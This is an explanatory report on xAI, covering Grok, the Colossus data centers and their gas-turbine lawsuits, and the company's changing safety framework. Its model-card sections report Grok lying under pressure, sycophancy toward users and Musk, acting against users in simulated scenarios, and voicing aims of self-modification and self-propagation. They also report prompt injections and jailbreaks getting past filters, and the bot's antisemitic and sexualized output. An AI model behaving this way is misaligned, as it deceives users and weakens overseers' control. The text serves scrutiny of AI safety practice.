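# xAI, Elon Musk's AI company: Grok, Colossus and its safety record

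## What is xAI, who owns it, and what are Grok and Colossus?

xAI is an American artificial intelligence company that Elon Musk founded in March 2023. It develops Grok, a family of AI models and the chatbot that runs on them, and it operates Colossus, a group of data centers in Memphis, Tennessee, and neighboring Southaven, Mississippi. SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, bought xAI in February 2026 and sold its own shares to the public that June. xAI in turn owns X, the former Twitter, where Grok answers users in public. It had more than 1,200 employees in 2025 and has its head office in Austin, Texas.

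The company has changed its name twice since the purchase, first to SpaceXAI on July 6, 2026. On September 29, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and five days later Musk agreed to an X user's suggestion to rename the company SpaceXSI (Constantin, 2026, *Elon Musk says SpaceXAI will be renamed SpaceXSI after Trump’s AI order*). By mid-October the company's website carried the new name, short for SpaceX Super Intelligence.

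xAI released Grok in November 2023, Grok-2 in August 2024, Grok 3 in February 2025, Grok 4 in July 2025 and Grok 4.1 that November. Releases came faster in 2026, with Grok 4.5 in July, Grok 4.6 in August and the newest, Grok 4.7, on September 21. Musk pitched Grok 4.5 as a lower-priced match for Opus, which had been Anthropic's top model family until shortly before then. According to Axios' *Scoop*, the company did not say that Grok 4.5 beat the largest and latest models from OpenAI or Anthropic. Some of Grok's ability came from a rival's models. Musk testified in April 2026 that xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models, which means training one model on the output of another.

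### From start-up to a division of SpaceX

Musk co-founded OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and left its board in 2018. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. The letter came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology. Musk incorporated xAI the same month. Eleven researchers joined him as co-founders, including Igor Babuschkin, a former Google DeepMind researcher who became chief engineer.

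Musk set up xAI in Nevada as a public-benefit corporation, a legal form whose directors must weigh a stated public good alongside shareholders' profit. By May 2024 the company had dropped that status. In March 2025 it merged with X in a share exchange that valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion after debt. SpaceX acquired the combined business on February 2, 2026, also for shares, in a deal that valued xAI at $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion. Musk controlled the companies on both sides of each deal, so the prices are weaker evidence than usual of what an independent buyer would have paid.

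Gaffney reports in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* that SpaceX raised $75 billion in its June 2026 share offering. In August SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor, a company that makes AI tools for programmers, for $60 billion in stock. Cursor's staff joined the xAI team, with whom they had already developed Grok 4.5.

By the end of March 2026, all of xAI's co-founders except Musk had left. Babuschkin left in August 2025 to start Babuschkin Ventures, an investment firm that backs AI safety research and start-ups. About half of the co-founders had gone by February 2026, when the company reorganized into four development teams. Guodong Zhang and Zihang Dai left in early March, during an audit by SpaceX and Tesla, and Ross Nordeen was the last to leave, later that month. In April, Michael Nicolls, who had worked on SpaceX's Starlink satellite service, became xAI's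 president.

### Truth-seeking as a plan for safety

xAI gives its mission as to "understand the universe". Musk has presented this from the beginning as a safety plan as well as a scientific ambition. In a television interview in April 2023 he described a "maximum truth-seeking AI", which he then meant to call TruthGPT, and complained that OpenAI was training ChatGPT to be politically correct. When he announced xAI that July he called a politically correct AI "incredibly dangerous" and offered as his example HAL 9000, the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. On Musk's reading, HAL kills its crew because its makers ordered it to lie to them.

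There are two arguments here. The first is that a developer who trains a model to give answers that contradict the model's best estimate is training it to deceive, and may not be able to limit the deception to a few sensitive subjects. The second is Musk's claim that an AI whose aim is to understand the universe would have a reason to keep people around, because a universe with humanity in it is more interesting than one without.

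The argument about lying has some force, because people can supervise a system far more easily if it tells them what it takes to be true. But this is a case for honesty, which governs what a system tells people, not what it tries to bring about. Accurate beliefs help an agent reach whatever aims it has, as an accurate floor plan helps a burglar, but they don't determine those aims. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the general point the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.

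The argument about curiosity is meant to fill that gap by making understanding itself the goal. The argument is weak, because being interested in something is different from caring how it fares. Biologists, for example, find fruit flies fascinating but kill millions of them. A system that wanted above all to understand human beings might learn most from experiments no human being would agree to, and it might also find a better use for the matter and energy that people need. Someone on Musk's side could reply that a good enough truth-seeker would also discover moral truths and act on them. That would be so only if moral truths exist and knowing them is enough to motivate any mind, whatever its goals, and philosophers dispute both claims.

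Developers cannot reward truth directly. They reward answers that a person, a test or another model has judged to be true, so the judges' errors and biases affect what the model learns. Musk was still promoting Grok as "maximally truth-seeking" in July 2026. The phrase describes a hope about training rather than a method, and Grok's offensive and sexual output has given critics plenty of reason to doubt that xAI has found the method.

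The Information reported in August 2026 that Musk, at his first meeting with Cursor's staff after the purchase, told them that AI models will inevitably become too advanced for humans to control, and that SpaceX must therefore build the technology before other companies do. Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, retells the report with open hostility and objects that the conclusion doesn't follow, because if nobody can control AI, it should not matter who builds it first. But it would matter if the builder shaped the system's character before humans lost control, and if that character then lasted. The outcome would then depend entirely on giving the system good aims, which is where the truth-seeking argument is weakest.

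Musk's position on slowing down AI development has been hard to reconcile with his conduct since he signed the pause letter and incorporated a competing AI company in the same month. On September 29, 2026, he was one of six technology leaders to sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Constantin describes as a voluntary pledge to set up internal controls and outside audits. Meanwhile, he has been building data centers about as fast as anyone ever has.

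xAI did take on a prominent safety adviser when it launched. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, and took the role at xAI for a symbolic salary of one dollar and no shares. Those terms spare him a financial interest in the company's success. They don't give him a say over what it releases, since an adviser can only advise. Hendrycks was still in the role in July 2025, when he publicly answered critics of the company's testing of Grok 4. Whether the arrangement outlasted the sale to SpaceX is unclear.

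### The money

xAI paid for its first years with a series of very large private rounds. SpaceXSI (2026), the company's own page of announcements, gives the dates and sizes of the three in the table.

| Date | Item | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Series B round | $6 billion |
| December 2024 | Series C round | $6 billion |
| 2025, full year | Revenue | $3.2 billion |
| 2025, full year | Operating loss | $6.4 billion |
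| January 2026 | Series E round | $20 billion |
| June 2026 | Share offering by SpaceX as a whole | $75 billion |

In 2025 the company's operating loss was twice its revenue. That revenue is a poor guide to what Grok earns, because it includes advertising and subscriptions from X, which xAI acquired in March of that year. At the 2025 rate of loss, the $20 billion raised in January 2026 would have lasted about three years, not counting spending on new buildings and chips. As part of SpaceX, xAI can draw on the money of a much larger company.

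xAI has also started renting out its computers. On May 6, 2026 it announced an agreement to give Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models and one of its main competitors, access to Colossus 1, the original Memphis site. Anthropic took all of the site's capacity. Google and the start-up Reflection AI are also customers. Cleanview, an energy-data firm that Gaffney cites, estimates that an AI data center can bring in $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt, or $10 billion to $12 billion per gigawatt. But xAI can't use the chips it rents out for Grok. Axios points out that Grok 4.5 was developed using the same pool of computing that xAI leases to Anthropic and Google, and that the company may have to choose between the two uses as its own needs grow.

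### Colossus

xAI built Colossus to train Grok, and speed was the point of it. Outsiders told Musk that a new data center would take 18 to 24 months. xAI instead took over an empty Electrolux appliance factory in South Memphis and had 100,000 Nvidia graphics processors, the chips on which most AI training runs, in place within 122 days. They went into service in September 2024, and the company doubled the number about three months later. By June 2025 the site held some 230,000.

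Colossus 2, the larger successor, is in Whitehaven, another part of Memphis, where xAI bought a million-square-foot building in March 2025. Most of its power comes from a plant just over the state line in Southaven. Gaffney counts Colossus 2 among the densest concentrations of computing power in the country. The first Colossus needed 150 megawatts when it opened. At the end of 2025, xAI bought a third building in Memphis, which was to bring the total to nearly 2 gigawatts. xAI says it aims for at least a million processors across the Memphis sites.

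In *Elon Is Doing It Again*, Knuhtsen, Ontiveros and Patel (2026) count 3.6 gigawatts of SpaceX data centers under construction at several sites in November 2026. The company's target for 2027 is about 13 gigawatts, which would be roughly as much capacity as Google has built since 1999. Knuhtsen and his coauthors think SpaceX can meet the target and have identified sites for more than 9 gigawatts. But having a site is only an early step toward a working data center, and in Memphis the difficulty has been finding electricity.

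### The gas turbines

The grid connection at the Electrolux factory could supply only 8 megawatts at first. xAI made up the difference with gas turbines on trailers, and aerial photographs from April 2025 showed 35 of them, with a combined capacity of 422 megawatts. Environmental groups said the company was running them illegally without air permits. The Shelby County Health Department, which regulates air pollution in Memphis, held that it had no authority over such generators unless they stayed in one place for more than 364 days. In July 2025 it granted xAI a permit.

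By then xAI was doing the same thing on a larger scale in Mississippi. The Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution, generally requires a permit for a large stationary source of pollution but treats mobile engines differently. That July, Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI that its turbines in Southaven would need no permit, because each sat on a trailer and would stay for less than 12 months. The company began with 18 turbines that summer. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026) reports that court filings put the number at 57 by June 2026. Reuters counted 59 in July, with potential emissions far above the threshold for federal permits. The turbines are in mostly Black communities that already have high rates of lung disease. State regulators counted 69 that month, more than twice the number xAI had previously acknowledged. Gaffney puts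 the plant's capacity by then at about 1,775 megawatts, which would make it one of the largest power stations in the state.

The NAACP, the civil rights organization, sued xAI and its subsidiary MZX Tech in April 2026. It alleged that the companies had installed at least 27 turbines without permits, and that these could emit about 1,700 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, a main ingredient of smog. The alleged figure has risen as the plant has grown, to over 5,000 tons, plus 47 tons of formaldehyde, which causes cancer, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*. These are the plaintiffs' figures, and no court has ruled on them. The NAACP wants pollution controls and civil penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. In May it also asked the judge to stop the turbines until xAI had permits. It argued that each turbine weighs 200,000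 pounds and is more than 100 feet long, and that there is "nothing 'mobile'" about the plant, according to Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Asks Judge to Order Elon Musk’s xAI to Shut Down* (2026).

xAI's first answer is that it did what the state told it. It also describes the turbines as a stopgap. Mississippi approved permits for a permanent gas plant at the site in March 2026, and DeSoto County News reports that the company expects to finish it early in 2027. At the end of July xAI agreed with the state regulator to take away all 69 temporary turbines, as Nguyen (2026), in *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027*, reports. The deadline is July 2027, so some of them could run for two years under an exemption meant for less than one. By the end of August the company said that it had shut down 11.

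xAI has resisted a faster shutdown of the plant, telling the court in August that "Grok would largely cease to function" if the power went off abruptly, as quoted in Benzinga's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sounds Alarm Over Power Shutdown* (2026). In October it told a federal appeals court that the American military "relies on Grok for targeting operations" in a current conflict, which it did not name. The Pentagon had awarded xAI a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025.

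The Trump administration took up the same theme in June 2026, when the Justice Department asked to join the case and have it dismissed, arguing that cutting off Colossus 2 would threaten national security and American progress in AI. The department also argued that the NAACP could not continue the suit over the government's objection, according to Law360's *DOJ Wants NAACP's Air Permit Suit Against XAI Tossed*. On October 19, Judge Debra M. Brown let the government join the case but rejected its claim that it could end the suit on its own authority, as The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026) explains. The department then filed a claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that the government does have that power.

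On October 30 Brown denied xAI's motion to dismiss, for reasons set out in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026). She accepted that the state regulator had told xAI it considered the turbines exempt, but ruled that this opinion did not bind a federal court and that the plant is not a mobile source under the federal rules Mississippi has adopted. She also rejected xAI's argument that the Constitution forbids private groups to bring such suits. The decision removes xAI's main legal defense but does not settle whether the company broke the law or what it would owe.

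A bigger grid connection would make the turbines less necessary. On November 29 Musk posted that the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal utility that supplies the region, was connecting Colossus 2 to a high-voltage line that would bring almost a gigawatt more. Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026) notes that the utility has given no figure or date, and the last approval on record was for more than 100 megawatts. Demand at the site is still growing. A month before that post, Musk had announced two more data centers for Southaven.

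## What rules has xAI set for dangerous models, and how have they changed?

xAI has published rules for the models it trains at Colossus. It first called them the Risk Management Framework and renamed them the Frontier AI Framework in December 2025. They cover malicious use, such as a terrorist asking Grok for help with a weapon, and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Sixteen AI companies, including xAI, promised to write such rules around a summit in Seoul in May 2024, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. xAI had until the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, to write its own.

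Over the following sixteen months, xAI added more procedural detail to its rules. But the rules went from including about a dozen sample numbers that an outsider could check Grok against to two firm ones, and then to none.

| Version | Restricted biology and chemistry questions | Lying on the MASK test | Condition for release |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 (draft) | No limit, but sample limits on six tests of knowledge and skill | Sample limit of 50% | Results within thresholds, unless benefits outweigh the risk |
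| August 2025 | Fewer than 1 in 20 answered | Fewer than 1 in 2 | Both thresholds, unless benefits outweigh the risk |
| December 2025 | Fewer than 1 in 20 answered | Fewer than 1 in 2 | As in August, with a review before release |
| June 2026 | No figure | No figure | xAI judges the risk acceptable |

### The draft and the missed deadline

On February 10, 2025, as the Paris summit opened, xAI (2025) published a draft of its rules for dangerous models and promised an updated version within three months. The most useful part of the draft was a table of tests, each with a sample threshold and a score for comparison. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about practical problems in virus laboratories, the sample threshold was 15%, and the average expert virologist scored 22.1%. On a test of hacking skill, the sample threshold was 30%, and the leading model of 2024 scored 35%.

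xAI's thresholds were scores that Grok had to stay under with its safeguards on, whereas other companies' thresholds usually mark the level of ability at which stronger safeguards must begin. xAI offered its figures only as examples and left the real ones to a later version of the rules. Taken literally, the examples were strict, since they would have required the public version of Grok to be worse at virology than virologists are.

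In the draft, xAI also proposed measuring whether a model favors gaining power, spreading models similar to itself, or keeping people from modifying its values. The next version omitted these tests, which address loss of control more directly than anything xAI has adopted since.

The draft applied only to future models "not currently in development". In a disclosure attached to the December 2025 framework, xAI (2025) says training of both Grok 3 and Grok 4 began around September 2024. The draft therefore covered neither of the main models that xAI released while the draft was current.

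Ten days after the first draft, xAI (2025) issued a revised draft that repeated the three-month promise. The revised draft added that Grok could answer otherwise dangerous requests if the information was already easy to find, for example through an internet search. On May 13, Wiggers (2025) reported in *xAI’s promised safety report is MIA* that the company had missed its deadline, as a watchdog group called The Midas Project had pointed out. If counted from the revised draft, the three months ended a week after the article. xAI published the final version on August 20, three months after that later deadline and more than a month after it released Grok 4.

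### Two thresholds and what they allow

In the final version, xAI (2025) cut the draft's list of thresholds to two, one for malicious use and one for loss of control, and said it planned to add more. It added none in December. It also dropped the draft's statement that safeguards are adequate "only if" Grok's results fall within the thresholds. xAI weakened some promises about emergencies too. In the draft, it promised to "immediately notify" law enforcement of an imminent threat, but from August it "may notify" them if it decides this is warranted.

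The threshold for malicious use concerns biology and chemistry. xAI worked with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, to write a private set of harmless and restricted questions, and Grok must answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted ones. A model that answered 4% of them would pass. If each attempt had an independent 4% chance of getting an answer, someone who tried 20 times would have about a 56% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.96^20).

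Real attempts aren't independent. A filter that blocks one wording will probably block similar ones, while a person who learns from each refusal may do better than the calculation suggests. An average also doesn't show which topics Grok answers on. A rate of 4% could mean that Grok occasionally answers on every topic, or that it always answers on one topic in 25, and these problems need different fixes. In xAI's favor, one answer is far from enough to build a weapon, and the company says it blocks help at several steps, so an attacker would need to get past its safeguards repeatedly.

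xAI's threshold for loss of control uses MASK, a set of 1,000 questions that test honesty under pressure. A tester questions the model in a situation that gives it an incentive to lie, then asks it separately, without the pressure, what it believes, and compares the two answers. The score is the share of questions on which the model's belief is consistent and its answer under pressure explicitly contradicts that belief. xAI requires a score below 50%, and evasive answers don't count against the model.

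That is a very low bar. More fundamentally, AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, first published on the forum LessWrong within weeks of the August framework, argues that MASK has "almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment", meaning an AI system pursuing harmful aims of its own. The LessWrong post adds that xAI treated agentic coding, in which a model writes and runs software over many steps, as out of scope for loss of control, although the MASK limit had no such exception.

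xAI's reason for the test is that a tendency to deceive may raise the overall risk of losing control, whatever form the loss takes. It tests for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, on the same grounds. It concedes that sound tests are hard to build, partly because a model that recognizes a test may behave differently in it.

The critics have the stronger argument. Lying matters for control, but MASK mostly measures whether a model lies when someone pressures it to, which is closer to excessive obedience than to rebellion. A model with harmful aims and good sense would tell the truth on MASK and lie only when it mattered. A good result is therefore weak evidence of safety, though a bad one is still worth knowing about.

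### California's law and the EU code

The December 2025 version is dated two days before California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect. That law requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks, publish a report on each new frontier model, and notify the state of critical safety incidents. xAI says its framework complies.

The law most visibly changed how xAI's text defined catastrophe. In August, xAI had focused on events in which weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism could kill more than 100 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The state's definition covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes at least $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model that evades its developer's control, or that acts without meaningful supervision in a way that would be a serious crime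 if a human did it. xAI adopted this wording and added that it would review risks such as "oversight evasion" before using a model extensively inside the company. It did not change its two existing thresholds.

The version of June 30, 2026, which appears to be the latest, was a more thorough rewrite that uses the terms of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (xAI, 2026). The code is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter, which xAI signed in 2025, commits companies to assess severe risks, release a model only if those risks are acceptable, and report serious incidents. The AI Act is binding on companies that offer models in Europe, as xAI does. SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) records that Grok 4.6 went on the EU market on August 12 and names a representative in Estonia.

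Several changes strengthen the rules. The list of main risks now includes harmful manipulation, in which a model's persuasiveness causes large-scale damage. Cyberattack is now a core risk. xAI had previously relied on Grok's ordinary refusals to prevent misuse for hacking, because outside tests put its models below a human professional. The company now writes that frontier models can already give attackers meaningful help. It commits to a full risk assessment at least once a year, and to smaller ones when, for example, it updates a model or a serious incident occurs. Its security plans must now consider state-backed thieves. It will release a model only if it finds the risks acceptable, whereas the earlier rules made an allowance for benefits that outweighed a bad test result.

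But the June text has no figure for what counts as acceptable. xAI removed both thresholds, along with the names of the tests and of the outside partners who helped it decide what to restrict, including SecureBio, the think tank RAND and the government's standards institute. The text refers to "risk tiers" and to evidence that a model has reached a threshold, but gives no values for either. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a sample text for companies that follow the EU code, sets out the same steps of identifying a risk, analyzing it and deciding whether to accept it, with placeholders for the developer to fill in. xAI's public version describes these steps but omits the details a reader would need to check the decision. The code gives the EU's AI Office access to a company's full framework, so regulators may see more than the public does.

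In earlier versions, xAI also promised that employees could report violations of the framework anonymously, with protection from retaliation. The June version drops that promise. It lists "(anonymous) reporting channels" as a possible way to gather information after release and "employee escalation" as one way xAI may learn of an incident, but neither is a commitment to employees. California law still requires large developers to give employees an anonymous internal reporting channel, so the change may make little practical difference.

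### The results xAI has published

xAI reports its own test results in model cards. It does not appear to have published one for Grok 4.7, the newest model. In the table below, the figures for Grok 4.5 come from the card for its successor.

| Model | Lying on MASK or a variant | Restricted biology and chemistry questions | Virology test, safeguards off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 43% | No figure | 60% (for developers), 71% (web) |
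| Grok 4.1 | 49% with reasoning, 46% without | Filter missed 3% (biology), 0% (chemistry) | 61% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27%, modified test | No figure | 54% |
| Grok 4.5 | 0.67%, MASK-Rectified | Failed to refuse 2.1% (biology), 3.3% (chemistry) | 65.5% |
| Grok 4.6 | 1.90%, MASK-Rectified | Failed to refuse 0% (both) | 67.4% |

Grok 4 lied 43% of the time on MASK with a system prompt telling it to be honest, which lowered the rate, according to xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025). xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports a rate of 49% for the version of Grok 4.1 that reasons before it answers, about one percentage point below the limit. xAI writes in the same card that honesty training made Grok 4.1 lie less. That may be true compared with the same model before training, but it lied more than Grok 4. Sycophancy also rose, from 7% for Grok 4 to 19% for Grok 4.1 with reasoning and 23% without.

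The lying rate then fell to 27% with Grok 4.20 in the spring of 2026, on what xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) calls a "modified version" of MASK. xAI suggests better instruction-following as a possible cause. If so, the drop is better evidence that the model follows instructions than that it aims to be honest.

SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) gives a rate of 1.9%, far below the rates in cards that used the old test, but the figures aren't comparable because the grading has changed. According to a footnote, the new test, MASK-Rectified, no longer counts an answer as a lie when the model is obviously playing a role. The change is defensible, since an actor who speaks a false line isn't lying. But asking a model to play a part, such as a spokesperson with something to hide, is also a natural way to press it to deceive someone, so the new rule could have removed a large share of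 the answers previously counted as lies. Measuring how much of the drop comes from the models themselves would require running old and new models under the same grading, and xAI has not published such a comparison. The rate nearly tripled from Grok 4.5 to Grok 4.6, which can be compared because SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* already uses the new test.

xAI has disclosed less about restricted questions. When it set the 1-in-20 threshold in August 2025, it did not report whether Grok 4 met it. For Grok 4.1, it reported how often restricted questions got past its input filter, a separate program that screens requests before they reach the model. The filter missed 3% of restricted biology questions and none of the chemistry ones, which is within the threshold, and the model might still refuse questions the filter misses. When the tester added a prompt injection, text designed to trick the system,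 the filter missed 20% of the biology questions and 12% of the chemistry ones. The framework did not specify whether the threshold applied to such attacks, but if it did, the filter alone would not have met it.

xAI wrote only that the filter stops "almost all" direct requests to Grok 4.20. The results for Grok 4.6 are better documented and mostly good. It refused every dangerous request in xAI's main biology and chemistry sets. On a harder set of questions that are not malicious but whose answers could help someone do harm, it refused 90.7% of the most severe, up from 83.3% for Grok 4.5.

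xAI trains Grok to refuse dangerous requests, tells it to do so again in its system prompt, and puts filters around the model. xAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026) says the company also monitors use after release for patterns of abuse, and that it considers the risk of refusing legitimate biologists and the risk of helping someone do harm "equally serious". This is a strange equivalence for a company whose framework is about mass death, although needless refusals do have a downside and affect far more people than attempted bioterrorism does.

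While testing Grok 4.1, xAI found that its earlier model cards had wrongly reported refusal rates for English prompts only, though it had described a test in six languages. Grok 4's near-perfect record on harmful requests therefore applied only to English. On the full test, Grok 4.1 answered 7% of harmful requests with reasoning enabled and 5% without it.

The largest deterioration in any of the model cards is in Grok's behavior as an agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks with software tools. In AgentHarm, a test of malicious tasks such as fraud, Grok 4 complied with 14% of requests and Grok 4.20 with 30%. In AgentDojo, where the attacker hides instructions in the material an agent works with, attacks succeeded 2% of the time against Grok 4 and 33% of the time against Grok 4.20. xAI published the new figures without the old ones beside them, although it included the old figures for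 other tests, and commented that the model "refuses most requests". It was more open about a related weakness. System prompts that encourage misuse worked on Grok 4.20 twice as often as on Grok 4, which xAI describes as a side effect of following such prompts better.

The same card also reports evidence on loss of control besides MASK. In simulated scenarios, Grok 4.20 acted against its user's interests in 14% of cases, down from 23% for Grok 4. The scenarios often included evidence of terrible wrongdoing by the user, so not every such act was a fault. When testers asked the model what it would do without any duties or constraints, its answers included modifying itself, increasing its intelligence and propagating itself. Such answers are poor evidence of what a model would actually do, but they are within what xAI had proposed to measure in its first draft, before it settled on MASK.

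Grok 4.6 is safer than Grok 4.5 on some measures and less safe on others. Its rate of compliance with a standard set of jailbreaks, prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards, fell from 0.73% to 0.04%. But its compliance rate on StrongREJECT, another jailbreak test, rose from 1.5% to 3.9%, and its failure rate in conversations about self-harm rose from 0.50% to 0.84%. These rates are low, but they can still mean many failures because a chatbot has so many conversations.

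The virology results raise the question of when xAI would consider a model too dangerous. Grok 4.6 scored 67.4%, three times the 22.1% that Götting and colleagues, who created the test, found for expert virologists answering questions in their own subfields. The comparison is rough. The experts had to pick out every correct statement, whereas xAI's earlier model cards call the test multiple-choice. If Grok had an easier format, its lead is smaller than it looks. The results in the cards for Grok 4 and 4.1 also excluded questions with images. Knowing how to fix a failed experiment is also only part of what an attacker would need.

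SpaceXAI nevertheless states in the card that Grok 4.6 scores below the framework's "safety thresholds" for dual-use knowledge, and it lists the virology test among those the thresholds cover. The public framework gives no values for these thresholds. The only limit xAI ever published for the virology test was the draft's sample figure of 15%, which applied to a model with its safeguards on. If SpaceXAI means that the 67.4% score itself is below a threshold, that threshold must be more than three times the experts' average.

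## What has gone wrong with Grok's output, and why?

Grok's best-known failures have been in areas where xAI's framework set no threshold. Between May 2025 and January 2026, Grok promoted a racial conspiracy theory in reply to questions about baseball, praised Hitler, looked up Musk's opinions before stating an opinion, and made enormous numbers of sexualized images of real women and children. xAI dealt with each of the first three, which were all text failures, within days by changing Grok's instructions. Regulators and courts have been dealing with the images ever since.

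### One edited line

A language model produces each word of an answer based on all the text that comes before it, starting with the system prompt. Grok's public replies on X all use the same system prompt, so an employee who edits one line of it can change every later reply without retraining the model.

In February 2025, users got Grok 3 to reveal an instruction to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI removed the instruction. Babuschkin, then the chief engineer, said a recent hire had added it without asking anyone.

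At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025, someone changed the prompt again. For hours, Grok inserted remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, the claim that the country's white farmers face an organized campaign of extermination, into answers on unrelated subjects. Musk has promoted the idea, which a South African court had called "clearly imagined" three months earlier. In some replies, Grok wrote that its creators had instructed it to accept the claim.

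xAI said the next day that an "unauthorized modification" had directed Grok to give a specific answer on a political topic, and that the person responsible had bypassed the usual review. It did not name the person or publish the wording. The likeliest explanation for the irrelevant answers is that the new line had no condition attached. A model tends to treat its standing instructions as relevant to whatever comes next, so unless the line tells it to wait for a question about South Africa, it may work the subject into an answer about baseball.

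xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, stop employees from changing them without review, and have staff monitor the bot around the clock. These were sensible responses to the cause it had named, a rogue employee, but a change that passes review can also be harmful.

### MechaHitler

On July 4, 2025, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok significantly. By the end of that weekend, xAI had added a line to Grok's published prompt telling it not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. By then, Grok was also replying to users with remarks about Jewish executives in Hollywood. On July 8 it praised Hitler, made insinuations about people with Jewish surnames, and called itself "MechaHitler", after a robot villain in a 1992 video game. xAI deleted posts, removed the line about political incorrectness, and switched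 off Grok's text replies on X.

Four days later the company apologized for "horrific behavior" and gave a different cause. It said an update late on July 7 had brought obsolete instructions back into the code that feeds the bot. The instructions, which were in force for 16 hours, told Grok to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, to reply like a human, and not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct.

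The mechanism is plausible. Grok's input includes the thread above a question, so an instruction to match the tone produces friendly answers in a friendly thread but can produce slurs in a thread full of them. Each reply then joins the thread and affects the tone of the next. Once users noticed, many provoked Grok on purpose, and Musk complained that it had been "too compliant to user prompts".

This explanation is incomplete. The remarks about Hollywood came before the update that xAI blamed, and an instruction to match a tone does not supply the content, which the model must have learned somewhere. xAI said the fault was independent of the underlying model, but Musk wrote within days that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt and that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". If he was right, the model still had a tendency to produce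 such remarks after xAI removed what had triggered them.

The episode also shows that publishing prompts helps outsiders find some problems but not others. They found the "politically incorrect" line because xAI had posted it on GitHub, but they could not have learned from the published prompt that old code elsewhere was adding other instructions. In its framework, xAI says that Grok's public use on X helps find risks. Public use did help find this problem, but only after Grok had posted antisemitic content to a mass audience for most of a day.

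### Asking what Musk thinks

xAI released Grok 4 on July 9, the day after the Hitler posts. Users soon noticed that when they asked for its view on a contested subject, such as the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, it sometimes searched X for Musk's posts before answering. The search appeared in the visible summary of its reasoning. Simon Willison, an independent programmer who reproduced the behavior, found nothing in the system prompt that told it to do so.

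xAI confirmed Willison's guess on July 15. Asked what it thought, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own, but that it was Grok 4, made by xAI, and so it looked for what the company or Musk had said. Nobody needs to have ordered this. A model that knows who made it, has a search tool, and has to produce an opinion can get there by itself. It is an awkward habit for a product that Musk promotes as maximally truth-seeking, because it replaces the question of what is true with the question of what the owner believes.

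A second fault had a similar origin. Grok 4 has no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web, found jokes about the older model's failure the previous week, and answered with "MechaHitler" or "Hitler".

xAI added instructions that Grok's answers should come from independent analysis rather than from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok, and that it should not trust outside sources about its own identity. That closed the route through the search tool. It probably did not remove the model's inclination to side with Musk. In November 2025, shortly after the release of Grok 4.1, Grok told users that Musk was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James, among other compliments. Musk blamed "adversarial prompting", meaning that users had manipulated it. xAI's own tests had found more sycophancy in Grok 4.1 than in Grok 4, which suggests the users did not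 have to push very hard.

Musk also intervenes in particular answers. In July 2025 Grok named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilization. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it, and by the next day Grok was naming low birth rates, one of his long-standing concerns. The change came from the owner using the system prompt as intended, not from a rogue employee, and the review process that xAI introduced in May offers no protection against him.

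### An image editor with weak safeguards

In May 2025, X users were already using Grok to sexualize photographs of women. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images made with AI* (Rankin, 2026) describes a lawsuit by the state of Virginia alleging that xAI made image generation and editing available to all users that December. By the turn of the year, making sexualized edits of strangers' photographs, including some of children, had become a craze.

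Software for faking nudes had existed for years, but a user had to find it, upload a photograph and find an audience for the result. Grok removed those steps by letting anyone reply to a stranger's photo with a short request and publishing the altered picture in the same thread. The subject's followers could see it there, and so could other users who might copy the idea. Nothing in the process checked whether the subject had agreed.

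It is unclear how far xAI's published instructions for Grok governed the image tool, but if they applied to images, they made matters worse. Virginia's lawyers quote xAI's prompt materials as telling Grok to "assume good intent" and as stating that words such as "teenage" or "girl" do not necessarily imply that someone is underage. The materials also forbade helping users who clearly intended to create child sexual abuse material. Assuming good intent is reasonable for written questions, since most people who ask about poisons do not plan to poison anyone. It makes much less sense for editing photographs, where the picture does the harm whatever the user intended.

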